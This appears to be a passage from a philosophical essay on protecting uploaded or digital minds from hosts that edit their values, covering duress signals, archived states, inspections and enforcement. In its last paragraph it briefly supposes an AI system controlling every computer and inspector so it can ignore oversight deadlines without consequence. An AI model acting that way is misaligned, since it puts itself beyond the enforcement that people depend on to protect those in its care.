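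Once Omar is unprofitable, the host edits him until he asks to die. The duress signal doesn't help, because he isn't aware of any duress. He couldn't have kept the signal secret anyway, because the host can read everything in his memory. Imanda and Rasmussen's system works only if the adversary is absent when the user enrols and can't read the user's secret keys.

The panel pauses him at the host's expense while investigators compare him with a saved state from an independent archive. They discover the edit, so the panel refuses the request and moves him to another host, where he can decide whether to undo it. This works only if the law required his original host to deposit saved states before that host had a reason to edit him.

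### Where the procedure breaks

If the host had rewritten Omar's values slowly from the first day, each archived version would differ only slightly from the last, and investigators might find no edit that stood out from ordinary change. An interview would not help either. The same problem may arise, in a milder form, with someone who has lived for years with a domineering relative.

Someone who wants to block a being's exit can also do so by rewriting the being. Black sees nothing incoherent in a being that regrets existing even though someone has hard-wired it to protect its own existence. If the wiring also stopped it from asking for help, the monthly visitor would receive no request. An inspector who could examine its design might notice the restriction, but she would still have to guess what the being would choose without it.

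None of the procedure's steps work if the controller can ignore them. A prison service can turn the assessor away if no court will enforce her right to enter. An AI system that controlled all the computers on which an upload could run, as well as the people or machines sent to inspect them, could miss any deadline without consequence. Even the nuclear arrangements relied on cooperation that nobody could guarantee, since Feaver and Geers write that the risks were tolerable only if commanders honoured the terms of their authority. Anyone considering becoming an upload would therefore need to find out first who could force the host to let an assessor in.
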